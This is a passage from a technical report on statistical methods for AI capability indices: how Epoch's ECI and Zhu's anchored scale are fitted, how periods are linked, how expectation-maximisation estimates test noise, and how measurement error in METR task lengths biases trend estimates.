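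Two indexes can use the same formula and many of the same models but still not share a scale if too few results connect their benchmarks. For example, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code for an internal index covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of reference notes, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because so few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

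### Why the newest benchmarks look too hard

A new benchmark usually has a few low scores and no high ones. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, because most scores lie on the flat bottom part of the curve.

Suppose a model scores 2% on a new benchmark with a slope of 1. The curve matches this score exactly if the difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's capability. Estimating the difficulty one unit too low gives a predicted score of 5.2%, an error of 3.2 percentage points, while estimating it one unit too high gives 0.7%, an error of only 1.3 points. Even an estimate four units too high misses by less than 2 points, since no prediction can fall below zero. Least squares therefore penalizes underestimates of the difficulty much more than overestimates. The slope adds to the uncertainty because a gap of 3.9 with a slope of 1 predicts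 the same score as a gap of 7.8 with a slope of 0.5. The analyst needs models at different points on the curve to distinguish these two cases.

If a new benchmark's difficulty estimate is still too high when models begin to solve its tasks, the first model to score 50% will appear more capable than it is, which can distort the capability trend. Refitting all models and benchmarks jointly should correct much of the error, because the new score lies on the steep part of the curve and helps locate the benchmark's difficulty. The error will remain if the analyst has already fixed the benchmark's parameters. A benchmark is safer to use as an anchor once several models have scores in the middle of the range.

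### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI builds on this model, but Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Ho and colleagues' estimates these models are about 0.84 units apart, so one of their units is worth roughly 24 ECI points. As Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. This agrees with the line that Ho and colleagues fitted between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, on which a doubling takes 0.19 of their units, or about 4.5 ECI points. METR's horizons have since become one of the inputs to the ECI, so agreement between the two is no longer an independent check.

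The index combined 41 benchmarks when Epoch AI wrote its *Overview*. It now combines 59 and scores 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Saturated tests such as GSM8K and HellaSwag remain in the fit because they connect models from 2023 to later ones. Epoch leaves out models released before 2023 because there is too little data on them.

Epoch adjusts some scores before fitting. It rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it corrects for known errors in benchmarks. About 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath had errors, so Epoch treats 57% as the highest possible score, and a model that solved 40% of the problems receives about 70%. Where a model has several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch uses its highest score on each benchmark. The highest of several noisy scores tends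 to be too high, so this favours models that evaluators ran in many settings.

Epoch enters the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath into the fit as separate benchmarks, but if a model has taken both, it uses only the corrected result. No model in the fit therefore connects the two versions directly, and they have to be linked through other benchmarks. Dropping the original result avoids counting nearly the same problems twice for one model, but it also discards the most direct evidence of how the correction changed the test's difficulty.

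Epoch has also switched its fitting method to Bayesian estimation, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope instead of one best value. The range comes from a large collection of draws, each a complete set of values that could have produced the observed scores. Epoch reports a model's average capability across the draws as its ECI, with an interval that contains 90% of the drawn values. Epoch gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

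In place of least squares, Epoch assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1. With μ for the expected score, the standard deviation is

2σ_b√(μ(1−μ))

Each benchmark has its own noise level σ_b, which is the standard deviation when the expected score is 50%. If σ_b is 0.1, a typical error is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% but only 2.8 points at 2%. Small errors near the ends of the scale now count for more than they did under least squares, so a score of 2% is stronger evidence against a prediction of nearly zero. This should reduce the overestimation of new benchmarks' difficulty, but a benchmark with no middling scores will still have a wide range of plausible difficulties.

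During the fit, WinoGrande no longer has a special role. Epoch requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. It then rescales each draw separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. If a draw puts the two reference models unusually close together, rescaling stretches all the other distances in that draw. The intervals therefore include uncertainty about the size of the unit, which matters more for models far from both reference points.

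Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on the lack of a good measure of AI ability, objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these intervals, as they do with IQ. The comparison is reasonable, and one of Ho and colleagues' checks supports it. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and both versions predicted held-out scores about equally well. On the straight line, equal rises in percentage points represent equal gains in capability, whereas the S-shaped curve, like the logit, gives more weight to rises near 0% and 100%. The choice of curve matters less for a model with middling scores on several benchmarks, because the two curves are similar in that range. It could matter a lot for a new frontier model that solves almost everything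 on some tests and almost nothing on the rest.

### Refitting everything or fixing the anchors

When a maintainer adds a benchmark, the simplest approach is to refit the whole table of scores. A joint refit uses all the evidence, including any evidence from new scores about how difficult the old benchmarks are. It also changes the capability estimates for models that nobody has retested.

Ho and colleagues' capability estimates shifted slightly when they added older data. Their main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards, and as a check they refitted the scale with about 100 earlier results included. GPT-4's estimated capability rose from 1.60 to 1.62, while GPT-5's, at its high setting, fell from 2.65 to 2.61. The gap between them shrank by 6%, from 1.05 to 0.99, although neither model had changed. Analysts should therefore not mix values from the two fits, just as they should not mix horizons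 from METR's two suites.

Epoch AI refits the ECI as data arrive. The forum post that launched it, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, included a rough plan to keep the reference values of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 when adding benchmarks, though Epoch AI says it may revisit them. Keeping these values prevents the whole scale from drifting, but other models' scores can still change. For example, if a refit increases the raw distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5% and leaves a newer model's raw distance from GPT-5 unchanged, the newer model's ECI would fall from 170 to about 169.

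Changes of this size matter when people compare neighbouring models. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A refit could erase a lead this small even if neither model changed. When a model's capability is near a benchmark's difficulty, one ECI point changes its expected score by about α/4, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI.

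The alternative is to estimate the difficulties and slopes of some benchmarks once, then hold them fixed. These anchors determine where new models and benchmarks fall on the scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for its separate indices of mathematics and software engineering. It takes the benchmark parameters from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. Epoch could not use this method for cybersecurity because the general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so it first had to refit an older, non-Bayesian version of the index with 34 additional benchmarks.

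Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applies fixed anchors to a much larger table, with 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The purpose is a price index for AI services that adjusts for quality, and a capability scale supplies the measure of quality. Zhu fits a straight line in logits:

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error

Here a and d correspond to Ho and colleagues' slope and difficulty. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, sets the scale with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

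An anchor has to connect old models with new ones. Zhu therefore required at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024, along with a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points among the scores of later models, so that the test still separated them. Ten benchmarks qualified:

- GPQA Diamond, MMLU, ARC (a set of school science questions), HellaSwag and WinoGrande
- GSM8K, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME
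- WeirdML and METR's time horizons

OTIS Mock AIME, WeirdML and the METR horizons all came out after July 2024. They qualified only because evaluators had run older models on them.

Zhu's first stage estimates the parameters of the ten anchors from the 480 models that were scored on at least one of them. The second stage keeps those parameters fixed and estimates the parameters of the other 54 benchmarks and the capabilities of all 782 models. As a result, a recent benchmark with very few scores (the smallest has five) cannot distort the connection between the two periods.

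A defect in an anchor, however, affects every model whose position depends on it. Developers had reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks, and an audit flagged six of the ten anchors for possible contamination. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six, the ranking of 496 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the distances between them changed. Based on the best estimate of each model's capability, the logarithm of quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.38 a year on the rebuilt scale, compared with 0.89 on the original. A maintainer who compares only rankings before and after changing the anchors could miss an error large enough to halve an annual rate of change. For the same reason, the 0.93 rank correlation between Zhu's scale and the ECI is weak evidence that the two scales put similar distances between models.

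The three designs differ in several other ways:

| | Ho and colleagues | Epoch AI (ECI) | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 264 models, 59 benchmarks | 782 models, 64 benchmarks |
| Fit | Least squares with a penalty | Bayesian, beta distribution | Maximum likelihood on logits |
| Noise | Same for every score | Specific to each benchmark | Same for every score, in logits |
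| Origin and unit | WinoGrande | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond |
| Estimation | All together | All together | Ten anchors first, then the rest |

Zhu also tried a beta distribution and separate noise levels, as in the ECI, but neither worked with maximum likelihood. The model could fit a benchmark with few scores almost perfectly, which drove that benchmark's estimated noise towards zero and made the likelihood grow without limit. Epoch's method probably avoids this because its priors make very small noise levels unlikely. An analyst who copies the ECI formula without those priors may have the same problem.

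For a historical trend, a joint refit is usually better, provided the analyst keeps the earlier editions and recalculates the entire series each time, so that every point comes from the same fit. Fixed anchors make more sense when other people have built on published values and need them to stay the same, as with a price index or a regulatory threshold. Even then, a periodic joint refit is a useful check. If the distances between models in the refit differ noticeably from those on the fixed scale, one or more of the anchors may have become unsuitable.

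### Carrying the uncertainty of the link forward

A third approach is to fit each period separately and then link the results. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, develop it for the Duolingo English Test, a language exam whose questions change continually. Refitting the full history at every update is expensive and can exceed a computer's memory. They instead fit each quarter by itself, which gives each quarter its own arbitrary origin and unit. To place it on the reference scale, they use

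θ_ref = Aθ + B

A and B are the values that bring the shared questions' curves in the two periods as close together as possible. The fit limits the influence of questions whose difficulty seems to have changed.

Jewsbury and colleagues calculate a new A and B for each draw, rather than one pair from the average results, and apply them to everything in that draw. The spread of the converted draws then includes the uncertainty of the link. Epoch likewise converts each draw of the ECI separately.

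In the six-model example, the link between A and B has a standard error of about 0.3 logits. In one draw the extra difficulty of B might be 1.6, and in another 2.2. The capability estimates for models 4 and 5 move up or down together because they share this link. If nothing else is uncertain, this shared error gives the trend a standard error of 0.07 logits per step. An analyst who gave each of the two models an independent error of 0.3 would get only 0.05, and one who treated the link as exact would get zero.

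After linking the quarters, Jewsbury and colleagues combine their estimates of each question. Each quarter's result includes prior assumptions about the questions, so multiplying the four results would count those assumptions four times and make the combined estimate look too certain. They therefore remove all four sets of assumptions and add one back.

They tested this on four quarters of exam data, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers, and compared the results with those from a joint fit. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.998 with the joint fit's, and the slopes at 0.991. The uncertainties were too small by 2% to 9% on average, depending on the parameter and on how many responses a question had.

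AI benchmarks differ from this exam in two ways. First, the method assumes that different people take the test in each period, but a bridge model appears in both, and substantial overlap would count some of the evidence twice. Assigning each model's results to only one period would avoid this but lose the direct comparisons that bridge models provide. Second, AI researchers have only a few dozen benchmarks to serve as common questions. If one of ten common questions changes in difficulty, it can shift the link between periods considerably, whereas one among thousands would hardly matter. The method would therefore suit AI data better if it used individual tasks as the common questions.

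### Benchmark averages and individual tasks

Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on a benchmark instead of its result on each question, so MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions become a single score per model. They chose averages because they wanted to cover a wide range of subjects and difficulties, and many benchmarks have no published task-by-task results.

When every benchmark gets equal weight, the capability estimate depends on how developers package tasks, which it should not. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 1 and its score on another implies 2. The combined estimate is 1.5. If someone splits the second benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the three scores imply 1, 2 and 2, and the estimate rises to 1.67 even though the model has answered the same questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark this way effectively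 doubles its weight.

Epoch's separate noise levels do not solve this problem, because the fit still treats the two halves as independent evidence. The ECI includes several related tests, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and CL-bench and CL-bench Life. These pairs differ from arbitrary halves because a harder sequel adds information. But a family of tests still influences the index more than a single test covering the same skills, so the result depends partly on how many sequels developers publish. A simple check is to combine each family into one score, or weight its members less, and see how far the trend moves.

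With task-level data, splitting a benchmark into several does not change the fit, because each task still enters once. An analyst can also remove a faulty task without discarding the rest of the benchmark, and can use unchanged tasks to link a revised version to the old one. However, a benchmark's number of tasks then determines its weight. MMLU would contribute about 160 times as many results as a benchmark with 100 tasks and could dominate the scale. Its questions also share a format and a source, so 16,000 answers contain less information than 16,000 independent answers would. The analyst still has to decide how much each subject should count, or add a term to the model for what tasks from the same benchmark have in common.

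For five benchmarks with readable question-level logs, Zhu estimated the models' abilities from their individual answers and compared the resulting rankings with the capability scale based on averages. The median rank correlation was 0.73, and three of the five reached 0.7, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10. The rankings differ in subject matter as well as level of detail, because each question-level estimate comes from one benchmark and the general scale comes from many. The chess result probably means that skill at chess puzzles has little to do with performance on the other tests. Question-level data would measure that skill more precisely but would not make it a better guide to general capability.

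## Estimating capability and test error together by expectation-maximisation

In a joint fit, a model's score on a precise test should count for more in its capability estimate than its score on a noisy one. The analyst could measure each test's noise by comparing its scores with the models' true capabilities if they were known. Since they aren't, expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with rough guesses for every test's difficulty and noise, uses them to estimate the capabilities, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

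Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, gave the method its name and general theory. They treat the observed data as an incomplete version of a larger data set that would be easy to analyse. In this report, the observed data are the benchmark scores, and the missing data are the models' capabilities.

### The model

Two equations describe the scores:

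θ_i = μ + γt_i + u_i

y_ik = θ_i − d_k + e_ik

The first equation describes the trend. Model i, released at time t_i, has capability θ_i. The trend starts at μ and rises by γ per time step, and u_i is the model's distance above or below it. These distances have variance τ². The second equation describes the tests. Model i's score on test k, in logits, is y_ik, the test's difficulty is d_k, and e_ik is the measurement error. Each test has its own error variance, σ_k². Both u and e are normally distributed with mean zero.

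This fit uses release dates, unlike that of Ho and colleagues, so it also estimates the growth rate γ. As before, the scores don't determine the scale's origin, so the analyst fixes one difficulty, here d_A = 0.

The error e_ik includes luck in the choice of tasks and any skill specific to a benchmark. For example, an AI model that is unusually good at chess will score above its general capability on a chess benchmark, and the difference counts as error. The equations assume that these errors average zero in every generation of models, so more iterations won't remove an error that grows over time.

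### The two steps

The expectation step, or E-step, estimates each model's capability from the current parameter values. There are several pieces of evidence about θ_i. The trend predicts μ + γt_i, and each score, converted to the capability scale, suggests y_ik + d_k. The E-step averages them, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

m_i = [(μ + γt_i)/τ² + Σ_k (y_ik + d_k)/σ_k²] / [1/τ² + Σ_k 1/σ_k²]

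v_i = 1 / [1/τ² + Σ_k 1/σ_k²]

The sums cover only the tests that model i took. The capability estimate is m_i, and its posterior variance is v_i, which measures the uncertainty that remains after combining the evidence. More scores, or more precise ones, make v_i smaller.

The maximisation step, or M-step, then updates the parameters:

- μ and γ are the intercept and slope of the least-squares line through the m_i.
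- d_k is the average of m_i − y_ik over the models that took test k.
- σ_k² is the average of (y_ik + d_k − m_i)² + v_i over the same models.
- τ² is the average of (m_i − μ − γt_i)² + v_i over all models.

The next E-step uses the new values. Real tests also differ in slope, which EM can estimate by regressing each test's scores on the capability estimates in the M-step.

Missing scores drop out of the sums, which is convenient when most of the table is empty. As Dempster and colleagues note, this is valid only if a score's value does not affect whether it is missing. If a developer leaves out a benchmark because its model did badly, this condition fails and the model's estimated capability will be too high.

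### One pass on the six-model example

The six-model example starts with μ = 0, γ = 1 and d_B = 1.9, with all three variances equal to 0.1. Every piece of evidence then has a precision of 10, so the E-step takes an unweighted average of the available values.

| Model (t) | Trend | From test A | From test B | Capability, m | Posterior variance, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | – | 0.05 | 0.050 |
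| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.13 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.87 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 4.0 | 4.00 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 4.8 | 4.90 | 0.050 |

For model 5, the converted B score is 4.8 and the trend prediction is 5, and the estimate is halfway between them, at 4.9. Models 2 and 3 have smaller posterior variance because they have two scores each.

In the M-step, the differences between capability and B score for models 2 to 5 are 1.83, 1.97, 1.90 and 2.00. Their average is the new difficulty, d_B = 1.925. The least-squares line through the six capabilities has slope γ = 0.975 and intercept μ = 0.045.

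The new error variance for test B is the average squared residual, 0.004, plus the average posterior variance, 0.042, which gives 0.046. The same calculation gives 0.045 for test A and 0.051 for τ².

Most of the new error variance comes from v_i. Leaving it out would give 0.004, about a tenth of the correct update. The capability estimates are based partly on the B scores, so they lie closer to those scores than the true capabilities do, and the residuals make the test look more precise than it is. On the next pass, the B scores would get about eleven times the weight they should have, which would pull the estimates even closer to them. E. M. L. Beale similarly warned, in the published discussion of Dempster and colleagues' paper, that replacing missing values with their expected values biases the estimated variances downwards.

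### Where the method comes from

Dempster and colleagues acknowledged that others, including H. O. Hartley in 1958, had proposed the algorithm many times for special cases. Their first illustration is a genetics problem in which 197 animals fall into four categories, and the first category, with 125 animals, is a mixture of two indistinguishable types. The E-step divides the 125 between the types according to the current estimate of a genetic parameter, and the M-step re-estimates the parameter from the divided counts. Starting from 0.5, the estimate settles at 0.6268 and is correct to seven decimal places after eight passes.

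They also proved that no pass can lower the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the current parameters. The M-step chooses the parameters that maximise the expected log-likelihood of the complete data, here the scores and capabilities together. The log-likelihood of the scores alone then rises by at least as much. So if the likelihood falls from one pass to the next, the code has a mistake.

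Three applications that resemble the benchmark problem soon followed. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene used EM to estimate the error rates of several raters who had judged the same cases, without knowing the correct answers. The raters correspond to benchmarks, and the true state of each case corresponds to a model's capability.

The second application was to item response theory, where the data are right and wrong answers to individual questions. As Mislevy (1984) describes, Bock and Aitkin estimated question parameters in 1981 by averaging over a distribution of ability, which is called marginal maximum likelihood. The E-step for these data has no simple formula like the one above, so the computer takes a grid of possible ability levels and calculates how probable each level is for each test-taker. It then adds up these probabilities to get the expected number of people at each level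 and the expected number of them who answered a question correctly. The M-step fits the question's curve to those counts. An analyst with task-by-task results for AI models would use this version.

Mislevy argues that conclusions about a population should come directly from the raw data, not from estimates of individual abilities. The worked pass shows why this matters for the spread of models around a trend. The six capability estimates scatter around the new line with a variance of only 0.006, while the estimate of τ² is 0.051. The E-step has pulled every model towards the line, so a plot of the m_i makes progress look smoother than the scores justify. When the variances are equal, a new model with one score that lies one logit above the trend will appear only half a logit above it in the plot. Analysts should therefore not look for a sudden acceleration in these estimates.

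The third application does not assume a straight-line trend. *An Approach to Time Series Smoothing and Forecasting Using the EM Algorithm* (Shumway and Stoffer, 1982) combines EM with the Kalman smoother, which estimates a hidden quantity that changes over time. The method allows for missing observations, and the paper applies it to an economic series. In a capability trend, the hidden quantity could be the level of the best available model, which would rise by an average amount each month plus a random change. This lets progress speed up and slow down, but there must be enough data to estimate how much it varies.

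### What happens without bridge models

EM returns a complete set of estimates even when nothing in the data connects the two tests. We can see this by deleting the B scores of models 2 and 3 from the example, holding the three variances at 0.1 so that only the overlap changes, and repeating the passes until the estimates converge.

| | Difficulty of B | Standard error | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|
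| With bridge models | 1.85 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Without bridge models | 1.78 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The two sets of estimates are almost identical, and both are close to the truth, but the second depends entirely on the assumed straight line. The four models with A scores have an average date of 1.5 and an average score of 1.5. The two with B scores have an average date of 4.5 and an average score of 2.5. If capability grew by γ per step, it rose by 3γ between the two groups while the scores rose by only 1. The model has to attribute the rest to the new test:

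d_B = 3γ − 1

The estimate of γ, 0.93, combines the slopes within each test, which are 0.94 on A and 0.80 on B. EM assumes that capability also grew at this rate between the tests and sets the difficulty of B to fit. The method therefore returns whatever trend is assumed between the tests, because the difficulty of B adjusts to match it. With the same scores, fixing γ at 0.5 would give a difficulty of 0.5, and fixing it at 1.5 would give 3.5.

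The same six scores would also fit a stall in capability between models 3 and 4, with B only 0.7 logits harder than A, but EM would still estimate the difference at 1.78 logits. The standard error of 0.69 doesn't account for this possibility because its calculation also assumes a straight-line trend.

The problem becomes visible if the analyst adds a parameter to the trend for a jump or stall at the join. The likelihood then has what Dempster and colleagues call a ridge, a line of parameter values that fit equally well. They show that EM converges to a single point on the ridge. The starting values determine which point it reaches. One run might start from a difficulty of 1.9 and no stall, and another from a difficulty of 0.7 and a stall of 1.2 logits. Their final estimates will differ by exactly 1.2 logits, but they will predict identical scores. Running the algorithm from several very different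 starting points is an easy way to test for missing links, as long as the trend can include a break.

Without overlap, the data also can't separate τ² from the error variances, because each model has only one score, which scatters around the trend with a variance of τ² + σ_k². An analyst in this position should choose a plausible range for d_B from outside evidence and report the trend at each end. In the example, a range from 0.7 to 1.7 gives growth of 0.68 to 0.91 logits per step.

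### Error variances that shrink to zero

The main advantage of this model is that it gives each test its own error variance, but estimating those variances is also where it most often fails. If we restore the bridge models and let EM update the variances freely, the error variance of test B falls from 0.1 to 0.046, 0.023, 0.012 and 0.008 over the first four passes. The error variance of test A falls in the same way, and both continue towards zero.

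This happens because models 2 and 3 both happen to score exactly 1.9 logits lower on B than on A. Apart from that constant difference, the two tests agree perfectly on the models that took both. The likelihood therefore grows without limit as the two test error variances approach zero and the fit attributes all the scatter to the models, so it has no maximum. The growth rate and difficulty still approach sensible values, 0.95 and 1.9, but the standard error of the link would be zero. The true errors are much larger. If each test has 100 tasks, the sampling of tasks alone produces an error variance of 0.04 at a score of 50%, and more near 0% or 100%.

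Two bridge models are an extreme case, but a milder form of the problem is common. In factor analysis, a related method that explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities, statisticians call an error variance of zero a Heywood case. In the discussion of the 1977 paper, Stephen Fienberg warned that EM might stop long before an analyst could recognise such a case. Dempster and colleagues agreed that this was a difficulty, since EM keeps slowing as a variance approaches zero. The last value printed may then be a small positive number that looks like a genuine estimate.

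Separate noise levels also failed this way in Zhu's fit, which used joint maximum likelihood instead of EM. That method makes every capability a free parameter, so it can match all the scores on one benchmark exactly, as long as each model has only one score there, regardless of how well it fits the other benchmarks. Benchmarks with few scores are the most vulnerable to this, because matching them exactly barely worsens the fit elsewhere.

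EM partly protects against this. It averages over the possible capabilities instead of choosing the one that fits best, so a single test with zero error no longer makes the likelihood infinite. In the six-model example, the likelihood could become infinite only if the estimated errors of both tests shrank to zero together.

Zhu therefore pooled the errors and estimated one standard deviation for all benchmarks, which came to 0.449 logits. That is about 11 percentage points for a score near 50%, and about 2 points for a score near 95%. Most of this error can't come from task sampling, at least on larger tests. The pooled variance is 0.20, five times the sampling variance of a 100-task test at a score of 50%. The rest must come from sources such as differences in how people ran the models and the models' uneven skills.

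Pooling makes the fit stable, but it treats a score on a small, noisy benchmark as being as precise as one on a benchmark with thousands of questions. It also treats each test as equally informative at every level of capability. As Zhu acknowledges, the fit then can't show when a benchmark has become saturated, so a separate measure is needed. Pooling wouldn't have fixed the six-model example either, because the tests agree perfectly and a shared variance would also go to zero.

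A compromise is to pull each test's variance towards a common value without making them all equal. The analyst adds the equivalent of ν extra scores with a typical variance s²:

σ_k² = (S_k + νs²)/(n_k + ν)

The M-step can estimate the variance of test k as (νs² + S_k)/(ν + n_k), where S_k is the sum of the n_k terms it would normally average. This is equivalent to placing a prior distribution on the variance, which Dempster and colleagues show how to include in the M-step. With ν = 4 and s² = 0.04, the variance of a test with four scores can't fall below 0.02, while a test with 200 scores is hardly affected. The choice of s² matters for tests with few scores, so the analyst should try several values, none lower than the sampling variance implied by the number of tasks in the test.

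### Slow convergence, local maxima and standard errors

Close to the solution, each pass of EM multiplies the remaining distance by a roughly constant factor. Dempster and colleagues show that this factor depends on how much information is missing. In their genetics example it is 0.13, so each pass adds nearly one decimal place of accuracy. Rolf Sundberg reported factors above 0.98 in his applications, and at 0.98 it takes 114 passes to add one decimal place.

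Slow convergence can mislead an analyst who stops when the estimates barely change. If each pass moves an estimate 0.98 times as far as the pass before, and the last pass moved it by 0.001, the estimate still has 49 times that distance to go, or about 0.05. This is most likely for a test with few bridge models, because the scores contain little information about its difficulty. It is safer to set a very small tolerance or to lengthen each step. John Nelder found that in one of his problems the steps could be too short by a factor of 10.

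EM raises the likelihood at each step, but it may stop at a local maximum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best one. Gordon Murray tested this for normally distributed data with missing values, a setting much like a table of benchmark scores. He ran EM from two starting points on many simulated data sets, and the two runs typically reached different solutions in about 5% of cases. In a real data set with eight variables, his two solutions were nearly the same except for one variance, which differed by a factor of 30. The usual precaution is to start from several points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. When variances can collapse towards zero, the analyst has to restrain them first, because otherwise the run closest to collapse will have the highest likelihood.

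EM also produces no standard errors for the parameters. The posterior variances v_i are calculated as if the parameters were known exactly, so they leave out the uncertainty in γ and d_k. The analyst also can't treat the m_i as data and take the standard error from the regression, because that ignores the uncertainty in the capabilities. If the six capabilities in the example had been observed directly, with τ² at 0.1, the standard error of γ would be √(0.1/17.5) = 0.08. With only the scores observed, and every variance held at 0.1, it is 0.13.

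Two common methods give the correct standard error. One calculates how sharply the likelihood of the observed scores curves around its maximum, since a flatter peak means more uncertainty. The other, the bootstrap, repeats the entire fit on many resampled or simulated data sets. In the discussion of the 1977 paper, Shelby Haberman argued that EM loses some of its appeal when standard errors are essential, because alternatives such as Newton–Raphson calculate the curvature as they go. An estimate of a capability trend always needs a standard error, so fitting one with EM requires this extra step.

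### Least squares, maximum likelihood and Bayesian fitting

EM finds a maximum-likelihood estimate, but other algorithms can maximise the same likelihood. The choice of algorithm matters less than how a method treats the capabilities and the errors.

| Method | Capabilities | Noise | AI index that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with a penalty | One free value per model | Same for every score | Ho and colleagues |
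| Joint maximum likelihood | One free value per model | One shared value, estimated | Zhu |
| Marginal maximum likelihood by EM | Averaged over a distribution around the trend | One value per test | None of these three |
| Bayesian estimation | A range of plausible values | One range per test | Epoch AI (the current ECI) |

Least squares is the simplest and fastest method. It needs no model of how capability changes over time, so it can't smooth a jump towards an assumed line, although its penalty pulls estimates towards zero, much as the E-step pulls them towards the trend. However, it doesn't estimate which benchmarks are noisy, and uncertainty has to be estimated separately. Ho and colleagues draw error bars by moving one model's capability away from its best-fit value until the loss, which the fit minimises, has risen by 5%. These bars show how tightly the data constrain an estimate,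 but they are not confidence intervals.

Joint maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the size of the errors, because choosing the best-fitting capability for every model has the same effect as leaving v_i out of the M-step. If every model had two scores, the estimated error variance would be about half the true value, and adding more models wouldn't help, because each would add another capability to estimate. Zhu's table has about six scores per model, so the effect should be smaller. With 4,605 scores and roughly 890 free parameters, the usual degrees-of-freedom correction would raise the error variance by about a quarter and the standard deviation from 0.449 to 0.50. This adjustment is rough because some scores are repeated measurements of the same model.

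Marginal maximum likelihood avoids most of this bias by averaging over the capabilities, but the analyst has to assume a distribution for them. This section assumes that average capability follows a straight line over time, which is a strong assumption for a model with few scores. A weaker assumption is that each period has its own average capability. This lets the rate of progress vary but makes bridge models indispensable.

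Bayesian estimation carries the uncertainty in the difficulties, slopes and variances into the capability estimates. The analyst has to choose the priors, and without bridge models those priors determine the distance between old and new tests, as the straight line did under EM. Fitting also takes longer than with EM.

For a trend that will be published with an interval, a Bayesian fit is usually better than EM. EM is more useful as a quick check on the Bayesian fit, or when a table of individual answers is too large for one. With either method, refitting without the release dates is worthwhile. If the growth rate changes noticeably, the original estimate relied partly on the assumed trend for information that was not in the scores.

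## Correcting for random measurement error

Once an analyst has estimated the size of the random errors, the right correction depends on where those errors enter the calculation. The same noisy capability estimates can give an unbiased growth rate in one regression and a badly biased coefficient in another.

### Where random error causes bias

When an analyst regresses scores on release dates, the outcome (the score) contains random error, but the predictor (the date) has almost none. The errors push some models above the trend line and others below it, and their effects on the slope average out. They therefore widen the trend's uncertainty interval without biasing the trend.

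When capability is instead the predictor, as in a regression of price on capability, random measurement error makes the fitted slope too small. This is the same attenuation that weakens the measured relationship between two benchmarks. Adding more models would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Errors in the scale used to measure models also cause bias. METR expresses capability in minutes of human working time, so an error in a task's length distorts the scale. Every model attempts the same tasks, so these errors don't average out across models as independent errors in their scores would.

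### The classical assumptions

Most corrections assume that the measured value is the true value plus a classical error. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* defines this as independent error that scatters the measurements around the true value. For a capability trend, the assumptions are that the error:

- averages zero
- does not depend on the model's true capability
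- behaves the same way in every generation of models

A constant average error does not matter if the analyst only wants a growth rate. For example, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts at a task. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR estimates that an arithmetic mean would give times about 25% longer. If every task time were 25% longer, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

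An average error that grows with each generation does bias the trend, and the corrections for random error do not remove that bias.

The size of the random error can also change over time. In Zhu's capability scale, the median standard error is 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026, because evaluators test frontier models on more benchmarks. This doesn't bias a regression of capability on release date, but the analyst should give better-measured models more weight. The appropriate weight is 1/(τ² + s²), where τ² is the variance of true capability around the trend and s is the model's standard error. With τ² = 0.275, a model with a standard error of 0.135 gets about four times the weight of one with a standard error of 1. Weighting by 1/s² would give it 55 times the weight, because that formula assumes every model's true capability falls exactly on the trend.

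### How noisy METR's task lengths are

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and uses the times from successful attempts. According to Fithian, each task typically gets about four attempts, but METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate for those.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, measured the noise in human timings and in researchers' estimates of task length for METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. For the timings, he compared successful attempts at the same task, and for the estimates, he used tasks whose length researchers had estimated before anyone was timed. He found that about 80% of single timings were within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4.

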